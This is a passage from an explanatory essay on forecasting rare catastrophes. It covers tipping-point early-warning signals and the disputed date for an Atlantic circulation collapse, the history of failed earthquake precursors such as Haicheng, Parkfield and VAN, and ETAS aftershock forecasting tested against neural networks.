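- There are only a few outliers, and the researchers already knew when the great crashes had happened when they chose how to measure losses. Sornette writes that no single method identifies dragon-kings and recommends a battery of tools, but more tools also mean more chances to find one by accident.
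- A lone giant is less surprising than it looks. In a pure power law, the chance that the largest event is more than k times the size of the second largest is 1 ÷ k^μ. For earthquake energies, with μ at 2/3 and k at 10, that is 22%. In about one region in five, then, the largest earthquake on record would have more than ten times the energy of the runner-up by luck alone.

Seismologists have had a version of this argument for decades. Some think that a large fault tends to produce "characteristic" earthquakes, which rupture its whole length and happen more often than the Gutenberg–Richter law implies. Narrow strips around the San Andreas and two other Californian fault zones do seem to show this excess of large earthquakes, but critics reply that it disappears when the region isn't divided into strips. Li and colleagues point to computer simulations in which some ruptures stop by themselves,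 at magnitude 6 to 6.5 at most, while others continue until a strong barrier stops them. That would be a physical difference between moderate and great earthquakes, but they concede that seismology still has no usable framework for testing whether large earthquakes are special. Sornette and Ouillon likewise call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

Sornette and Ouillon also make the moral argument that belief in black swans encourages irresponsibility, because nobody can be responsible for a catastrophe that is a pure surprise. The belief may well have that effect on some bankers, but this isn't evidence that catastrophes give warning.

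In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) restated the goal as diagnosis instead of prophecy. A competent doctor recognises symptoms and risk factors that call for action without naming the moment when a patient will fall ill, and an analyst could similarly say that a market has become unstable without naming the day of the crash. Sornette reports that his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in the Chinese stock market.

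This claim is more modest than predicting a date, and probably easier to defend. But a list of successes leaves out the false alarms, which are needed to judge a warning sign, just as doctors need to know how often a symptom appears in patients who stay well.

### Why systems slow down near a tipping point

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which a small further change moves a system into a different state. The usual illustration is a ball in a bowl. While the bowl is deep, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. As changing conditions make the bowl shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and the same random pushes carry it farther from the centre. At the tipping point, one side of the bowl has flattened out and the ball rolls away. Researchers call the increase in recovery time *critical slowing down*.

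The simplest model of it is a first-order autoregression:

x(t) = φ x(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, φ is the share of a disturbance that is still there one step later, and ε is a random shock with variance σ². In a steady state x has the same variance V at every step, so V = φ²V + σ², which gives V = σ² ÷ (1 − φ²). With the variance of the shocks set to 1, the model behaves as follows:

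| φ | Steps to recover halfway from a shock | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

The shocks are the same in every row. The recovery time and the variance both grow without limit as φ approaches 1, the tipping point. φ is also the correlation between successive values, called the autocorrelation, so anyone with a long enough record can estimate it without knowing what drives the system.

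The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that the mathematics near a tipping point is much the same whatever the system is made of. Rising variance and autocorrelation might therefore warn of the collapse of a fishery, a shift of climate, a market crash or an epileptic seizure, even where nobody can model the system in detail. A 2008 study had found that autocorrelation rose before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. The method is attractive for rare disasters because it seems to need no earlier collapse of the same system to learn from.

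Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, describes several ways in which it can fail:

- *A shift without slowing.* A large random shock can throw the ball out of a bowl that is still deep. A system can also tip before it reaches the threshold if conditions change too fast for it to keep up. Under fast change, the statistical signals may become detectable only after the point of no return.
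- *Slowing without a great shift.* Systems also slow down before minor or reversible changes. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have found four alternative states, some of them only partial collapses, and slowing alone doesn't reveal which would come next.
- *The wrong measurement.* Not every quantity in a complicated system slows down. In several climate models the strength of the Atlantic circulation gives no statistical warning before the circulation collapses.

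Studying only past collapses can also make the method look better than it is. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold but sometimes collapsed by chance. They examined only the systems that had collapsed, as a researcher who studies historical collapses does, and found too many false warning signals. This is probably because a stable system usually needs a run of shocks in the same direction to collapse, and such a run by itself raises the variance and the autocorrelation. The signals found before eight ancient climate shifts are therefore weak evidence of how often the same signals appear when no shift follows.

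### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt makes the northern water dense enough to sink, which helps to sustain the circulation. This creates a positive feedback, because a weaker circulation brings less salt north and may weaken further. In some climate models, enough fresh water or warming makes the circulation collapse.

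Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used critical slowing down to estimate when this will happen. Their method has four steps:

1. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they used a stand-in: the surface temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming.
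2. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in 50-year windows, and found that both had been above their normal range since about 1970.
3. They assumed that the circulation follows the simplest equation for a tipping point, dx/dt = −A(x − m)² − λ, plus random noise. In this equation the rate of recovery from a small disturbance is 2√(A|λ|), which falls to zero as λ rises to zero.
4. They assumed that λ has risen in a straight line since 1924, and extended the line until it reached zero.

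The estimated tipping year is now 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. In their April 2023 preprint, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2057, with an interval from 2034 to 2128. The article as first published that July gave an interval from 2025 to 2095, which began only two years after publication. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) then reported two coding errors in the estimation in the archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, and the journal published their *Author Correction* in August 2025.

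The assumptions are a bigger problem than the coding errors. The confidence interval assumes that the equation, the straight line and the stand-in are all correct. When the Ditlevsens subtracted the global temperature once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123, with an interval from 2075 to 2288. They preferred subtracting it twice because the result agreed better with more direct estimates of the circulation for 1957 to 2004. But this one choice moves the estimate by 58 years, which is more than the 44 years between the published estimate and the upper end of its interval.

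Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argue that nobody can extrapolate a tipping date from historical records, even if a tipping point exists and is getting closer. In 2021 one of them, Niklas Boers, reported warning signals in the Atlantic circulation, so he disputes the date more than the concern about a collapse. Climate models suggest less danger, at least this century. The Ditlevsens acknowledge that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged a collapse before 2100 very unlikely, though with only medium confidence, but they reply that the models are probably biased towards stability.

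Short records would limit the method even if all its assumptions held. With the parameters that the Ditlevsens estimated, a rise in variance is a reliable warning only between about 60 and 20 years before the threshold. Earlier than that, 50 years of data are too few to detect the change, and later, a random shock will probably tip the system before it reaches the threshold. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

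Some researchers have looked for signals with a more direct physical connection to the collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* and found that the classical statistical signals depended on which years they analysed. They proposed monitoring the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, and concluded from reconstructions of recent conditions that the real circulation is on its way to tipping. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) reported another candidate in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*. In their detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites show a northward drift since 1993, but no such jump. Forecasters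 also can't learn much about a precursor's false alarm rate from one simulation.

Researchers do not even agree on whether the circulation has weakened so far. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models* (2025) inferred that a tipping point is approaching, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) suggests that the circulation has not weakened. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussions of 61 specialists at a workshop in June 2026. They broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the climate warms, and that about 20 years of direct measurements are too few to isolate a human influence. They also broadly agreed that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false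 positives. They disagreed about whether the circulation has weakened since 1850, whether it can tip under realistic conditions, and whether North Atlantic surface temperatures are a reliable stand-in for it, as the Ditlevsens' forecast assumes.

Lohmann adds that a climate collapse caused by people has no precedent on which to check the method, whereas earthquakes and crashes have a record. Ancient collapses are a doubtful substitute, because the workshop found that the evidence for a complete shutdown of the circulation is less robust than researchers once thought. Lohmann also points out that the signals were appealing because they needed no detailed model of the system, but such a model is needed to tell whether a signal means a full collapse or a minor rearrangement.

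The circulation may not have a fixed threshold. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), research at Utrecht University suggests that the speed of warming could determine whether the circulation survives. The Ditlevsens' date assumes that current trends continue, so large cuts in emissions could make it wrong without showing that the method was bad. A decade without a collapse would also be almost no evidence against the forecast, because if the published interval is exactly right, the circulation has only a 2.5% chance of reaching its threshold before 2037.

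## The search for signs that an earthquake is coming

Seismologists who look for warning signs have an advantage over researchers who study the Atlantic circulation, because they can test a proposed sign fairly within a few years. An earthquake of magnitude 7 or more happens somewhere about every three weeks. People have proposed signs for more than a century, but none has yet passed such a test well enough to support a prediction.

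### What a usable precursor would have to do

A mayor could act on a precursor only if it appeared before most large earthquakes and rarely at other times, and if it indicated roughly where the earthquake would strike and how large it would be. Someone would also have to recognise the precursor in a single case, while it was happening. Many published precursors are averages over dozens of earthquakes, or patterns that a researcher found afterwards.

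Around 1990 a group of prediction researchers set minimum conditions for taking a proposed warning sign seriously. Its proponents had to define the anomaly precisely, state the ratio of signal to noise, show that more than one station had detected it, and disclose failures as well as successes. The group invited nominations and received 31. According to Geller and colleagues, none met all the conditions. The group still put three on a preliminary list, including one that a single station had recorded before a single earthquake.

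### Foreshocks

Foreshocks, which are earthquakes that precede a larger one nearby, are the best-established precursor. Seismologists have found them before about 40% of moderate and large earthquakes, though the figure depends on how small an earthquake they count. As far as anyone can tell, foreshocks look like other small earthquakes, which makes them much less useful as a warning. ICEF (2011), the full report of the commission that Italy appointed after L'Aquila, notes that seismologists cannot physically distinguish a foreshock from an unrelated background earthquake until the sequence is over.

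Worldwide, an earthquake has a 5% chance of being followed by a larger one within a week, but the second is usually only slightly larger. If these larger earthquakes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law with b at 1, one in a hundred of them is at least two magnitude units above the first. A magnitude-5 earthquake would then have about a 0.05% chance of being followed by a magnitude 7 or more within the week. That may be many times the usual chance for the area, but if a town evacuated after every magnitude 5, about 1,999 of every 2,000 evacuations would be false alarms.

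Small tremors are more useful as warnings where people cause the earthquakes. *Tiny tremors can’t always warn when fracking will trigger a bigger quake* (Gramling, 2026) reports on a study of 70,000 earthquakes, in which tiny tremors often, but not always, preceded the larger ones linked to fracking. An operator can respond by halting fluid injection, which costs far less than evacuating a town, so the tremors may be worth acting on even with many false alarms.

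### Haicheng and Tangshan

The most famous earthquake prediction relied on foreshocks. On the evening of 4 February 1975 a magnitude-7.3 earthquake struck Haicheng, in the Chinese province of Liaoning, after many people had left their homes. China's government said it had predicted the earthquake, and some Western scientists took this as confirmation that prediction was possible.

People in Liaoning had been reporting changes in groundwater, tilting ground, odd electric currents and strange animal behaviour. Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction* notes that some of these anomalies came from irrigation. After a magnitude-5.2 earthquake on 22 December 1974, the provincial earthquake office predicted another of about magnitude 5 by 5 January. In response, 600 oil workers stayed away from work, but no such earthquake came. Then the region had 33 small earthquakes in the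 first three days of February, and one of magnitude 5.1 on the morning of the 4th. Some local officials ordered people out, others left without orders, and a projectionist in one village showed films outdoors to lure people from their houses. The large earthquake came at 7:36 p.m.

Kelin Wang and colleagues examined the records and interviewed witnesses for a 2006 paper. They found no official short-term prediction, according to That's Mags' *This Day in History*, and concluded that foreshocks alone triggered the final decisions to warn and evacuate. They called the episode "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgement, and good luck". An archived USGS page, *Historic Earthquakes*, gives the older story that officials ordered the evacuation of Haicheng the day before. The account from Wang's team is more reliable because it draws on the records.

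The reported death toll also rose, from very few in early reports to 1,328 in a Chinese publication of 1988 and 2,041 according to Wang's team. The region had about a million people. The evacuations saved lives, but so did timber-framed houses that withstood the shaking, and the time of day, because the more dangerous brick schools, offices and shops were mostly empty.

Nearly 18 months later, at 3:42 a.m. on 28 July 1976, a magnitude-7.8 earthquake levelled most of the city of Tangshan and killed about 242,000 people by the official count. It had no foreshocks. Amateur observers there had noted some anomalies, but China's earthquake administration was concentrating on other regions.

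In *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020), Sornette and colleagues counted every kind of reported anomaly together, from well levels to soil resistivity, and found that the number accelerated before the earthquakes. This is weak evidence of a precursor, because the count covers only the run-up to two disasters and so doesn't show how often a similar burst of reports was followed by no earthquake. People who expect an earthquake also tend to report more anomalies, especially once they have felt foreshocks.

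### Parkfield

American seismologists installed many instruments at Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, because an earthquake seemed due there. Parkfield had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. At that interval the next would come in 1988, and the USGS expected it by 1993.

The individual intervals varied considerably around the average, at 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Their standard deviation is about 7 years, so a window of two standard deviations either side of 1988 would have run from about 1973 to 2002. William Bakun and Allan Lindh, who made the forecast in 1985, got a narrower window by treating the 1934 earthquake as about ten years early, a choice that had a large effect because there were only five intervals.

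The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, 11 years after the window closed. It had the expected magnitude and broke the expected stretch of fault, though the rupture ran in the opposite direction to those of 1934 and 1966.

The experiment's main result was that the instruments gave no clear warning of the earthquake. Seismometers, strainmeters, GPS receivers and creepmeters, which measure slow movement across a fault, were all in place. The seismologist Lucy Jones told Science Friday that there were "absolutely no precursors", which may be slightly too strong. *Precursory moment release scales with earthquake magnitude* (2019) cites a later paper by David Shelly, who inferred from faint tremor that the fault may have slipped at depth before the earthquake. But Shelly published this in 2009, and nobody had raised an alarm in 2004.

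As at Parkfield, a long-term prediction failed in Japan. Researchers there had predicted a great earthquake in the Tokai region since 1976, but Geller and colleagues point out that it had not happened by 1997. Meanwhile, destructive earthquakes at Loma Prieta (1989), Northridge (1994) and Kobe (1995) struck faults for which nobody had issued a long-term prediction.

### Electrical signals in Greece

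Researchers disagreed about whether a long series of earthquake predictions in Greece had succeeded. In the early 1980s the physicists Panayiotis Varotsos, Kessar Alexopoulos and Konstantinos Nomikos began recording voltages between electrodes in the ground. They thought that rock emits electric currents as it nears breaking point, because rising stress rearranges electrically charged defects in its crystals. Using this method, called VAN after their initials, they issued predictions when they saw what they took to be such signals.

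A prediction is more likely to succeed by chance if it allows more error in place, size and date, and if the area has a lot of earthquakes, as Greece does. Suppose that earthquakes large and near enough to count as a success happen at random 12 times a year, and that each prediction stays open for three weeks. About half of all predictions would then succeed by chance. Because earthquakes cluster, predictions made while the area is already active are even more likely to do so.

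Critics concluded that VAN's record was no better than chance. The method's supporters replied that the critics had used the wrong earthquake catalogue and the wrong criteria for success. In 1996 *Geophysical Research Letters* devoted a special issue to the argument. Geller and colleagues, several of whom had published such critiques, also cited a study by Gruszow and colleagues that traced some of the signals to industrial sources. They said the controversy had lasted so long mainly because Varotsos had not stated the claims as unambiguous, testable hypotheses. This is their most persuasive criticism, because a prospective test with fixed windows and a fixed reference model would probably have settled the matter within a few years.

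### GPS records before 90 earthquakes

Sudden rupture is only one of the ways in which a fault behaves, as Martínez-Garzón (2026), in *Leer entre los terremotos*, explains. Faults also slip slowly, without any shaking. In laboratory experiments slow slip regularly speeds up just before a sudden rupture, so a real fault might do the same. The movement at the surface would be far too small to see at one GPS station, so Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet added together records from thousands of them in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, describe the method:

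1. They collected GPS positions at five-minute intervals for the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. This gave 3,026 records from stations within 500 km.
2. For each record they calculated g, the movement that slow slip at the starting point of the coming earthquake would cause at that station.
3. At each time t they took the dot product of g and the actual movement u, which is positive when the two point in roughly the same direction. They divided it by the square of the station's noise level, σ.
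4. They added up the results for all the stations and all the earthquakes:

S(t) = Σ (u(t) · g) ÷ σ²

If no fault is slipping, S should fluctuate around zero, but it rose over roughly the last two hours. Bletery and Nocquet interpreted this as accelerating slip, equivalent on average to an earthquake of magnitude 6.3. When they repeated the calculation at 100,000 sets of random times, only 0.03% of the sets had a rise as strong and steady.

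Adding up records works because independent errors largely cancel. Averaging 3,026 independent records makes the noise about 55 times smaller than in a single record. But neighbouring stations share some errors, for example from the atmosphere or the satellites' orbits, and these don't cancel in the same way. Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, writing on the website *Earthquake Insights*, removed the movement that the stations around each earthquake had in common, and the rise disappeared. When they used only the common movement, a similar rise appeared.

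Bletery and Nocquet confirmed both results but disputed the conclusion. They added an artificial slip signal to real noise from the previous day and found that the correction removed it too, so the correction could also have removed a genuine signal. However, they also report that with noise from other periods the correction usually made the artificial signal clearer, which considerably weakens their argument.

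Their other tests gave mixed results. The rise is strongest when they assume the true locations of the earthquakes and roughly the true directions of slip, as one would expect if the slip were real. But when they shuffled the expected movements among the stations that recorded each earthquake, 6.5% of the shuffles gave at least as strong a rise, which is much weaker evidence than 0.03%. The typical shuffle also gave a fairly strong rise, so they think shared noise may account for a significant part of the rise they observed. Without the three earthquakes that contribute most to the total, the signal is much weaker. Adding 19 more earthquakes strengthened it on their preferred measure, although the total dipped in the final minutes.

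Shared noise therefore probably explains much of the rise and may explain all of it. Even if the signal is real, it is an average across earthquakes, and Bletery and Nocquet can't tell whether it comes from all of them or only a few. The geophysicist Roland Bürgmann, quoted in SciTechDaily, thought it unclear whether anyone could ever measure such slip before a single earthquake accurately enough to give a useful warning.

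### The ratio of small to large earthquakes

Several of the more promising studies of 2025 and 2026 concern b, the slope in the Gutenberg–Richter law. A lower b means a larger share of earthquakes are large. In laboratory tests, b falls as the stress on a rock rises, so a fall in b along a fault might mean the fault is close to rupture.

*Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* describes a "traffic light" for use after a moderate or large earthquake. The light is red if b has fallen at least 10% below its background value, which suggests that a larger earthquake may follow. It is green if b has risen by at least 10%. After a magnitude-6.4 earthquake near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, b fell by about 23%, which counts as red. A magnitude-7.1 earthquake struck the next day, and b then rose by about 26%, which counts as green. If b starts at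 1, a 23% fall means about five times as many earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more for the same number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more.

Ridgecrest is a striking case, but the researchers applied the rule after the earthquakes had happened. They used only data from before each alert. The 10% threshold is also small compared with the usual error. The standard error of b is about b ÷ √N, where N is the number of earthquakes in the sample. With 100 earthquakes, chance alone will shift the estimate by 10% or more about a third of the time. Seismometers also miss many small earthquakes just after a large one, which can lead to an underestimate of b.

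*Spatiotemporal Analysis for Frequency-Magnitude Distribution of Earthquakes Across Mainland China* (2026) uses a method that reduces the bias from uneven monitoring. It reports significant falls in b before several Chinese earthquakes, including those at Tangshan and, in 2008, Wenchuan. Its most detailed example is an earthquake at Jiuzhaigou, where b was low for a long time beforehand and high afterwards. The paper warns, however, that one case studied in hindsight doesn't establish forecasting skill.

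So far, b may be a better guide to where an earthquake will happen than to when. According to *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* (2026), a magnitude-7.1 earthquake in southern Japan started in a zone where b was only 0.6 to 0.8, and much of the largest slip crossed an area that an earlier study had marked. But b had been low there for years, so it could not be used to predict when the earthquake would come. Elsewhere, b has not been a reliable guide to location either. In a prospective five-year test in Italy, models that used differences in b from place to place performed poorly overall.

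Other recent studies began with earthquakes that had already happened and looked backwards:

- *Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) found unusual patterns in background seismic noise days before five earthquakes, including the 2023 disaster in Turkey and Syria. It doesn't offer them as a signal for operational use.
- A study in *Nature Communications* used machine learning to sort small earthquakes into families. As the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (2026) reports, it found distinctive clustering weeks to months before some large earthquakes, but not before others.
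- *A global dataset of fluid-based pre-seismic anomalies in crustal environments* (2026) gathers reports of changes in groundwater and in gases such as radon, the basis of a disputed prediction at L'Aquila. Because it collects studies that reported an anomaly before an earthquake, it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

### Not found, or impossible to find?

Geller and colleagues relied on both the record of past searches and the theory that a great earthquake is a small one that didn't stop. Researchers had reported thousands of anomalies, but generally only after the earthquake, often at a single point, and in patterns that varied from one earthquake to the next. Kagan, one of the four, concluded in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?* (1997) that random noise could explain the reported cases. Geller and colleagues thought that each failure lowered the odds that the next attempt would succeed,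 and that it was unwise to invest heavily in monitoring possible precursors. They wrote that it made no practical difference whether prediction was impossible or "just fiendishly difficult".

The distinction matters for deciding whether to keep looking, because failed studies are weaker evidence against a usable precursor if they had little chance of finding one. Suppose the initial probability that one exists is 50%. After 20 independent failures, each by a study with a 10% chance of finding it if it exists, the probability falls to 11%. If each study had only a 1% chance, because its instruments were too crude or measured the wrong thing, the probability is still 45%.

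Wyss likewise objected that Geller and colleagues were giving up too soon, and compared them to the experts of Columbus's time who said that nobody could reach India by sailing west and that funding the attempt was a waste. (The experts were right about India, so the comparison doesn't help Wyss as much as it was meant to.)

In 1999 *Nature* ran a seven-week debate on whether reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was a realistic goal, which Zhuang and Sornette (2026) summarise in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*. Some contributors thought that decades without a reproducible precursor cast serious doubt on prediction. Others answered that observations were limited, that nobody properly understood how ruptures begin, and that multidisciplinary research had been underfunded. A third group took a middle position and rejected the yes-or-no question. They argued that earthquakes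 are neither regular nor completely random, since they cluster in time and occur largely on faults, and that researchers could try to measure how predictable they are.

In 2006 the seismologist Thomas Jordan defined *intrinsic predictability* as the degree to which a fault system's past and present state determines its future, regardless of what anyone can observe. A century of failed searches is direct evidence about what people can forecast with their instruments and models, but only indirect evidence about intrinsic predictability.

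The best argument that earthquake prediction is impossible concerns the size of the earthquake. As Jones told Science Friday, nobody knows why one rupture stops after 10 centimetres and another after 10 kilometres. If the answer depends on what the rupture runs into, Jones argues, the information needed to predict the magnitude doesn't exist before the earthquake begins. This probably goes too far. The rock ahead of the rupture already has a certain strength and stress, so the information exists, but as in the sandpile, nobody can obtain it.

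A precursor could also be too weak to detect. Laboratory experiments suggest that slip before an earthquake increases with the earthquake's magnitude, so it should be easiest to detect before the largest earthquakes. Hirose and colleagues searched records of ground tilt for slow slip before Japan's magnitude-9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011. Bletery and Nocquet report that the search found none, and that any slip it missed must have been equivalent to an earthquake below magnitude 6.4.

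## Earthquake probabilities from clustering and fault history

Earthquakes have no known reliable precursor, so official bodies estimate their probabilities from records of past earthquakes. They base forecasts for the next few days or weeks on recent earthquakes, because one earthquake tends to set off others nearby. To forecast the next few decades, they use the dates of a fault's past ruptures, because a fault that has just slipped needs time to build up stress again.

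Just after a great earthquake, clustering methods give a far higher than normal chance of earthquakes nearby, while methods based on fault history predict a long wait before the same rupture repeats. Both forecasts can be right because most aftershocks break small patches or neighbouring faults, and very few rupture the whole fault again.

### Earthquakes that trigger earthquakes

The standard short-term model is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, give a simple version that covers time but not place:

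λ(t) = μ + Σ k(mⱼ) g(t − tⱼ)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t. The sum runs over every earlier earthquake j, which had magnitude mⱼ and happened at time tⱼ. The other parts are:

- μ, the *background rate*: the number of earthquakes per day that no earlier earthquake triggered, usually a constant.
- k(m), the *productivity*: how strongly an earthquake of magnitude m triggers others. It grows exponentially with magnitude, often almost tenfold per unit.
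- g, the *Omori decay*: how triggering fades. In the 1890s the seismologist Fusakichi Omori found that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake. Modellers write g as 1 ÷ (t + c)^p, with p close to 1 and c a small fraction of a day.

The sum also includes aftershocks, so each aftershock can trigger its own. This is why the model is called "epidemic". Fuller versions add a term for distance.

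As an example, suppose a region the size of California has a background rate of 0.2 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a day. (California averaged 0.177 a day of magnitude 3.95 or more between 1981 and early 2009, aftershocks included, according to *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009).) Let k(m) be 0.005 × 10^(m − 4), c be 0.01 days and p be 1.1. A magnitude-7 earthquake strikes, and a magnitude 6 follows nine days later. One day after that, ignoring all the smaller earthquakes, the rate is:

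| Source | Calculation | Earthquakes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Background | μ | 0.20 |
| Magnitude 7, ten days ago | 5 ÷ 10.01^1.1 | 0.40 |
| Magnitude 6, one day ago | 0.5 ÷ 1.01^1.1 | 0.49 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

The magnitude 6 now contributes more than the magnitude 7, although its productivity is only a tenth as large, because it is so recent.

If sizes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law with a b-value of 1, one in a thousand of these earthquakes will have a magnitude of 7 or more. The chance of one that large in the next day is therefore about 0.11%, compared with 0.02% from the background alone, a probability gain of about five for the whole region. A probability gain means little unless the forecaster also states the area, because nearly all the extra earthquakes would happen near the first rupture. If the area near the rupture normally has 1% of the region's background earthquakes, the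 gain there is almost 450, though the chance is still only 0.09% a day.

In ETAS, a foreshock is an ordinary earthquake that happened to trigger a larger one, which fits seismologists' failure to tell foreshocks apart from other small earthquakes. ETAS can't warn of the first earthquake in a new sequence, because the rate rises only after an earthquake has happened. *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (2026) found the same limit in a neural network trained on 1,000 years of simulated ETAS earthquakes. The network's output gave no sign of new activity in the month it began, because the simulations contained no such signs to learn from.

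### Three official systems

*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that government agencies in Italy, New Zealand, California, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS. The agencies use it in different ways and for different readers.

Italy developed its current forecasting system after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 and the prosecution of scientists that followed. The national institute of geophysics and volcanology combines several clustering models, including versions of ETAS, and weights them by how well each has performed so far. It calculates earthquake probabilities for the coming week across the country, and updates them daily and after any earthquake of about magnitude 3.5 or more. The forecasts go mainly to the civil protection department rather than the public.

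New Zealand's forecasters published tables of expected aftershocks during the Canterbury earthquake sequence of 2010 and 2011, which included the earthquake that killed 185 people in Christchurch. They also combined short-term clustering with longer-term models to give engineers a forecast for the coming decades, which they needed to rebuild the city. After the Kaikōura earthquake of 2016, the forecasters added plain-language scenarios, each with a probability.

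The USGS publishes a forecast after most U.S. earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. It gives the expected number of aftershocks above several magnitudes, and the chance of at least one, for the next day, week, month and year. Its earlier forecasts used a simpler formula from 1989 that attributes all aftershocks to one main earthquake. That formula works poorly when later earthquakes set off new bursts of aftershocks, which ETAS was designed to handle.

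One model for California combines the two kinds of forecast by adding ETAS to a map of known faults. Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza (2025), in *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting*, consider it more robust than a purely statistical forecast. Physics-based models that calculate how each rupture changes the stress on nearby faults can compete with ETAS where researchers have good data on the faults, but purely statistical models often do better.

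### Prospective tests

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network, collects forecasts, or the computer code that will produce them, before the earthquakes happen. Its Italian experiment began on 1 August 2009 with eighteen forecasts covering five or ten years, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010).

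An earlier Californian experiment tested five-year forecasts beginning in 2006. The test area had 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, and the most successful forecast was one of the simplest. Its developers had mapped past small earthquakes, smoothed the map, and assumed that larger ones would happen in the same places.

Stockman and colleagues report that ETAS has performed consistently well at next-day forecasts in CSEP's prospective experiments. They also ran CSEP's tests on past data for California from 2007 to early 2020, with ETAS fitted only to earlier years. For each day, they simulated the earthquakes 10,000 times and checked whether the real ones fell within the simulated range. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days. ETAS passed on 95.8% of days for the number of earthquakes, 92.0% for their locations and 93.8% for their magnitudes.

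But most of those days were quiet, and a pass rate gives a quiet day as much weight as the day after a large earthquake. None of the models tested did well on the days with the most earthquakes. After a magnitude-7.2 earthquake just south of the California border in 2010, all of them forecast too few aftershocks at first.

One cause of such errors, the assumption that earthquakes within a forecast period are independent, is easy to fix. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, divided the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia into large cells and counted earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more each week. Six of the 2,448 cell-weeks had three or more. Forecasts that took the expected number from ETAS but assumed independence within the week implied only 0.72 such cell-weeks. An earthquake on Monday may trigger others by Thursday, so a forecast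 can get the expected number about right and still make the chance of a burst far too low. Adding one parameter for extra scatter raised the figure to 4.45. In a blind test on earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026, the forecasts that assumed independence failed again, and all but one of those with extra scatter passed.

### Neural networks against ETAS

Neural networks have greatly improved the detection of small earthquakes, and some catalogues now contain up to ten times as many as before. Forecasting has not improved as much. According to *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026), neural forecasts match statistical ones, with modest gains at best, and have not yet beaten a well-calibrated ETAS model on a shared benchmark.

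Stockman and colleagues built that benchmark and used it to test five neural models whose developers had reported good results for earthquakes but had never compared them with ETAS. An older benchmark, used for several of these models, excluded November 2010 to December 2011 in Japan as an outlier, and so omitted the magnitude-9 Tohoku earthquake and its aftershocks. It also alternated training and test periods, so the models could learn from the aftershocks of the earthquakes they were tested on.

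None of the five neural networks outperformed ETAS overall on the new benchmark. Some did slightly better in quiet periods, when ETAS's constant background rate is a poor approximation, but they did worse during large sequences. This isn't strong evidence that neural networks can't forecast earthquakes, because none of the five used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and some considered only the last 20 events, so a magnitude 7 earthquake would soon drop out of their input.

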